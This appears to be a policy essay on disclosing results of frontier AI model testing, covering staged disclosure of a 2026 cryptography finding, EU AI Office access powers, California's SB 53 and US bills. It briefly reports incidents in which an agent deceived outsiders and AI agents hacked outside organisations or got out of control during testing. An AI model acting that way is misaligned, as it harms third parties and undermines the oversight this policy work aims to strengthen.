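The argument against publishing full test results is strongest for biology. A software company can patch a flaw once it knows about it, but vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop, and some threats may have neither. A government would be irresponsible to publish a model's most useful answers about making a pathogen more dangerous, even to prove that its developer should have withheld the model.

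Even a vague finding can help attackers. Someone who doesn't know whether an attack is possible may not spend months trying it. If a government announces that a model succeeded at it in a test, they learn that their effort could succeed, and perhaps which model to try. Companies may also tell testers less if they expect everything they say to become public.

### The cryptography announcement

An example from 5 December 2026 involved testing by companies rather than a government. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

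This is staged disclosure, which security researchers have long used for software flaws. The people who can repair a flaw hear about it first, the public gets a warning, and the details follow once it is safe, if at all. Here, the companies told the American government before anyone else. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards that resist attacks by quantum computers. Three days later the companies told the public that the weaknesses didn't affect these standards, and that they would switch to them earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

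Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), so the public didn't have to rely on the companies' claims. A second expert body can therefore vouch for a finding without publishing the method. It has to be independent enough to be credible, which is another reason for more than one government to test frontier models.

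Partial disclosure left people guessing which systems were at risk, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). People who heard early also had more time to prepare than others did.

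Saying nothing would probably have been worse. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third company or a hostile government might too. The owners of vulnerable systems also need a reason to pay for new cryptography. But the companies chose what to say and when. A government that used staged disclosure for its own tests could be stricter by setting a date for each stage and requiring officials to explain any delay.

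### Publishing everything except the method

Most of what voters need to know about a government test isn't dangerous. Officials could publish these facts about a frontier model without explaining how to misuse it:

- that they tested it, which version they had and for how long
- which dangers they tested for, and which they didn't
- the overall result, for example whether it gave a novice substantial help
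- what they asked the company to do, and whether it agreed.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 comes close to this for biology. It gives the share of sensitive questions the model answered but does not print the questions themselves. AISI went further in its incident report and could still explain what had gone wrong without publishing the malicious code.

Defenders of secrecy can rightly object that even a vague overall result sometimes helps attackers work out where to look, but companies already announce such results. OpenAI, for example, classifies its Astra model as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A government that confirmed or disputed this rating would give the public a second opinion while revealing little that attackers couldn't get from OpenAI.

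If a test revealed something unexpected, such as a new way to attack a power grid, officials could delay even the summary until engineers had repaired the flaw. They would have more trouble justifying secrecy about their decision to allow or block the model's release. Voters can't judge a government for allowing a release despite a serious danger, or for keeping a safe model off the market, if they don't know that it made a decision.

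A short summary such as "no serious concerns" can also mislead, because it could follow six weeks of testing with full access or three days with a restricted version. AISI and CAISI should therefore publish how long they tested and what access they had alongside the result. Where officials can't show the public their evidence, they could show it to members of parliament with security clearance, or to another country's testers, and publish whether those reviewers agreed with the conclusion.

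### Europe can demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to require companies to provide documents, evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 staff when Stan (2026) described it in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. AISI and CAISI can get this kind of access only if a company agrees.

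The public gains much less. Outside experts who carry out an evaluation must keep what they learn confidential. If the Commission starts proceedings that could lead to a fine, the company can see the file, except for its competitors' secrets, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. The regulation gives journalists and researchers no equivalent right, so they would have to use Regulation 1049/2001, as Breyer did.

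In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can disclose information that a company calls confidential if it isn't confidential or if there is an overriding interest in releasing it. The company has a week to object, after which the Commission can overrule the objection with a reasoned decision. Article 78 of the AI Act contains no such balancing test. However, there might be no public record of an evaluation that never leads to proceedings, so people may hear about the models that fail but not about how the Commission examined those that pass.

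The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, in what may be the first enforcement test of the AI Act. It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that get out of control during testing (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A published decision would settle that question even if the Commission redacted every technical detail.

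### California makes companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts the main duty to publish on companies. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The public therefore gets some risk information about every major release without waiting for a government test.

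The weakness is that companies assess their own work. They can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they have to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they have to keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible, and governments could apply it to themselves. A reader who knows that a company removed two pages of biology results for public safety reasons can at least ask somebody with access whether that was justified.

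Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary without names. The summary might not include an incident like AISI's, in which the Mythos 5 agent deceived outsiders and caused no known harm. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

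In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving public bodies the means to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the public will have to rely mostly on what companies report about themselves.

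### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals are before Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's publication duties would remain in force.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so critics could find it harder to judge the regulator's decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators would probably see more than AISI does, but working beside a company's staff every day could make them reluctant to criticise the company.

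An approval system would at least produce a formal decision, which the informal requests of 2026 did not. People would probably notice if the government blocked a model they were expecting. They would learn much less from an approval, unless the regulator had to explain what it had tested and why it approved the model. Whichever bill advances, Congress could require the regulator to publish a short statement with each decision, including approvals, and to set a date for reviewing anything it withheld.
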